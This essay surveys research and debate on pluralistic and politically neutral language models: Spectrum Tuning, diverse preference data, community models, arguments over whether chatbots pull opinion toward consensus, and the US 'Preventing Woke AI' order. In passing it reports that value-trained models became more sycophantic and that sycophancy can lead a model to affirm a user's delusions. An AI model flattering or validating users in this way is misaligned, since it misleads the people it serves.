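In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to train a base model. Each training sequence describes a source of answers and then lists many answers from it, such as one person's survey responses. The model learns to predict each answer from the ones before it. Before it has seen any of a person's responses, it does best by giving each answer a probability that matches how common the answer is. As it sees more responses, it does best by adjusting its predictions to that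 person. The same training encourages both distributional and steerable pluralism.

The researchers applied this to three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on new datasets. In 21 comparisons of how well a model matched a target distribution, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10, tied in 10 and lost in 1. Ordinary post-trained versions did worse than the base models throughout. Spectrum Tuning also produced more variety on tasks with many valid answers. Given a description of the task and 100 attempts, Gemma produced about 6 different valid answers after ordinary post-training and about 40 after Spectrum Tuning.

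The same study found that ordinary post-training often makes models worse at adapting to examples in a prompt, lowering accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raising it in 7. This may partly explain why GPT-4o learned so little from twenty prose passages from the 1910s.

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are about as capable as base models and generally do worse on standard tests than ordinary assistants. They also often ignore precise instructions, such as a request for an answer in five words. A pollster might accept these limitations, but a company probably wouldn't replace its main assistant with such a model.

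Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the preference data. Developers usually ask people to choose between answers that a model has generated independently of one another. If all the answers are secular, nobody can choose a religious one. Using 21 different models to generate the answers didn't solve this, because the models lean the same way.

Asking one model for four answers at once, and telling it that they should "represent diverse values", raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. The researchers also fine-tuned models to prefer a particular value. Models trained on the usual answers beat the original model only about as often as chance, while those trained on the varied answers beat it 70 to 90 percent of the time. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this shows that a model can learn the judge's idea of traditional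 values, which may not be what traditional people want.

The researchers used the method to collect 233,319 preference comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. These data alone don't make a model pluralist, because a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices may still get an assistant that suits the average person. Someone therefore has to decide whether to personalize the answers, present several or look for a compromise.

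Another option is a separate model for each community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several community-specific models and a further model merges their contributions into one answer. The paper's own method trains a single small model to present several perspectives on its own. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which requires fewer resources because it adapts one model to a group from a few examples in its context.

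Training a separate model for each community could have side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 15 values, such as honesty, privacy and humour, one value at a time. Training on one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrary ones, as we would expect if values come in bundles. The models also became more validating, more sycophantic and more humanlike in their language, whichever value the researchers chose. A community's model might therefore flatter its members as well as represent them. People who consult different models would also lose a common source for settling disputes, which some writers consider the main benefit of a shared default.

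### The case for convergence

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, begins with an argument on X about an immigration agent who shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over and whether the shooting was justified. Grok answered no to both, which annoyed many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, and attributes this to similar pretraining on similar text.

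Matthews argues that the printing press and social media pushed people's pictures of the world apart, while American network television brought them closer together because three channels with similar approaches reached most households. He expects chatbots to have the same effect as network television, because they behave in much the same way for everyone who asks a short question. His main doubt is that sycophancy can lead a model to support one user's delusions after a long conversation.

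Hvylya reports that the philosopher Dan Williams builds on this argument. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling language models a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media had moved it toward the public. He thinks people may accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot because it doesn't threaten their status as a condescending human expert can.

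Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to test the idea with data from the Cooperative Election Study. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) reports that he concluded Grok nudges people toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them toward the centre-left. All four would therefore draw people away from the extremes. He also found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections.

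But From Arse to Elbow describes the analysis as comparing chatbots' responses with public opinion. A gap between the two shows which way a chatbot would influence people if they listened to it, but not whether anyone changes their opinion.

### The case against

From Arse to Elbow disputes that the centre is free of ideology. It argues that calling a position moderate is a way to limit political argument, and that some opinions now considered fringe will turn out to be right. The essay also challenges the link between moderation and expertise, because news organizations that gave climate sceptics equal time for balance moved away from the experts.

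The essay also objects to Burn-Murdoch's data, arguing that the position he treats as far left was roughly Barack Obama's, so moving someone away from it would hardly rescue them from extremism. The chatbots' leanings also matched their owners' preferences, which counts against the claim that the technology itself pulls toward objective reality. The later test on the 2026 midterms strengthens this objection, since Grok nearly always chose Republicans and GPT nearly always chose Democrats. Such diversity between models is unattractive if each user talks to only one of them.

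Matthews accepts part of the criticism, writing that network television brought people together around a limited and slanted consensus. In 1961 the head of CBS fired correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in support of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things without trouble, because the mood of the country and its news organizations had changed.

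According to Hvylya, Williams argues that social media helped populists less by spreading fake news than by exposing voters to views already widespread outside the elite. If so, many of the views that gained ground were values and grievances, which fact-checking can't refute. A technology that returned influence to experts would then change both which facts people hear and whose values they hear.

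### Facts without values

The questions about the Minneapolis shooting show how closely facts and values can be connected. Video can help settle which way a car was moving. But two people who agree on everything it shows could still disagree about whether an officer was justified in shooting, because that also depends on the law and on how much danger an officer should accept before killing someone.

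Sorensen and colleagues' definitions suggest a way to separate questions that have a correct answer from those that don't. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. A model could give one answer to the first kind of question and a range of answers to the second. For example, it would state plainly that humans are warming the climate, then set out several views on how much the present generation should pay to stop it.

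To some extent, models can already agree on facts without agreeing on priorities. Grok's answers, for example, are in line with climate science but show less concern about the environment than its rivals' answers do. In Timoneda's conversations, most of the systems kept to one position on climate change whatever the user's politics, which suggests that sycophantic models can still give users the same account of well-established facts.

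The separation will never be complete, because somebody has to decide which questions have a correct answer. From Arse to Elbow complains that centrists have labelled many left-wing criticisms as conspiracy theories in order to dismiss them. The selection of facts also matters. An answer about immigration could open with crime figures or with labour shortages, and every sentence could be accurate either way.

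These problems are serious in borderline cases, but they don't make the distinction useless. Most factual questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a photograph is genuine or what a law says, have answers that don't depend much on liberal or conservative values. It therefore seems possible to get much of the convergence on facts that Matthews hopes for with considerably less convergence on values. It is still a prediction, though, that ordinary use will bring people's factual beliefs closer together.

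### What a neutral model would have to do

In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, as quoted in The Argument, warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort the quality and accuracy of their output.

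Truthfulness and neutrality can conflict when one party disputes a well-established fact. A model that follows the evidence will look partisan to that party, but one that takes a middle position will be less accurate. Under the order, bias is objectionable because it makes output less accurate, and that reasoning would favour following the evidence. But an agency applying the order must still decide what the evidence shows, and the officials who run the agency answer to a political party.

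On questions of value, "neutral" could mean declining to answer, taking a position halfway between the parties, treating requests from both sides equally, or setting out every reasonable view. These meanings require different models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that one study found a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints a model's answers cover and how politically neutral they are. A buyer who chooses a model for its neutral-sounding answers might therefore get one that omits more viewpoints.

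Matching the public wouldn't satisfy the order either. A model that reproduced Americans' opinions in proportion would sometimes endorse a conspiracy theory, and it would give individual users partisan answers even if those answers balanced out overall. Equal treatment is easier to check, because an agency could ask a model to argue for and against the same policy and compare the quality of the results, as Anthropic's test does. The comparison wouldn't remove the model's default view, but it would show whether people who reject that view can still get good help.

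A single standard could also make already similar models more alike. Developers who want government contracts may prefer to maintain one version of a model for all their customers. If so, the government's definition of neutrality would shape the answers that everyone else gets.
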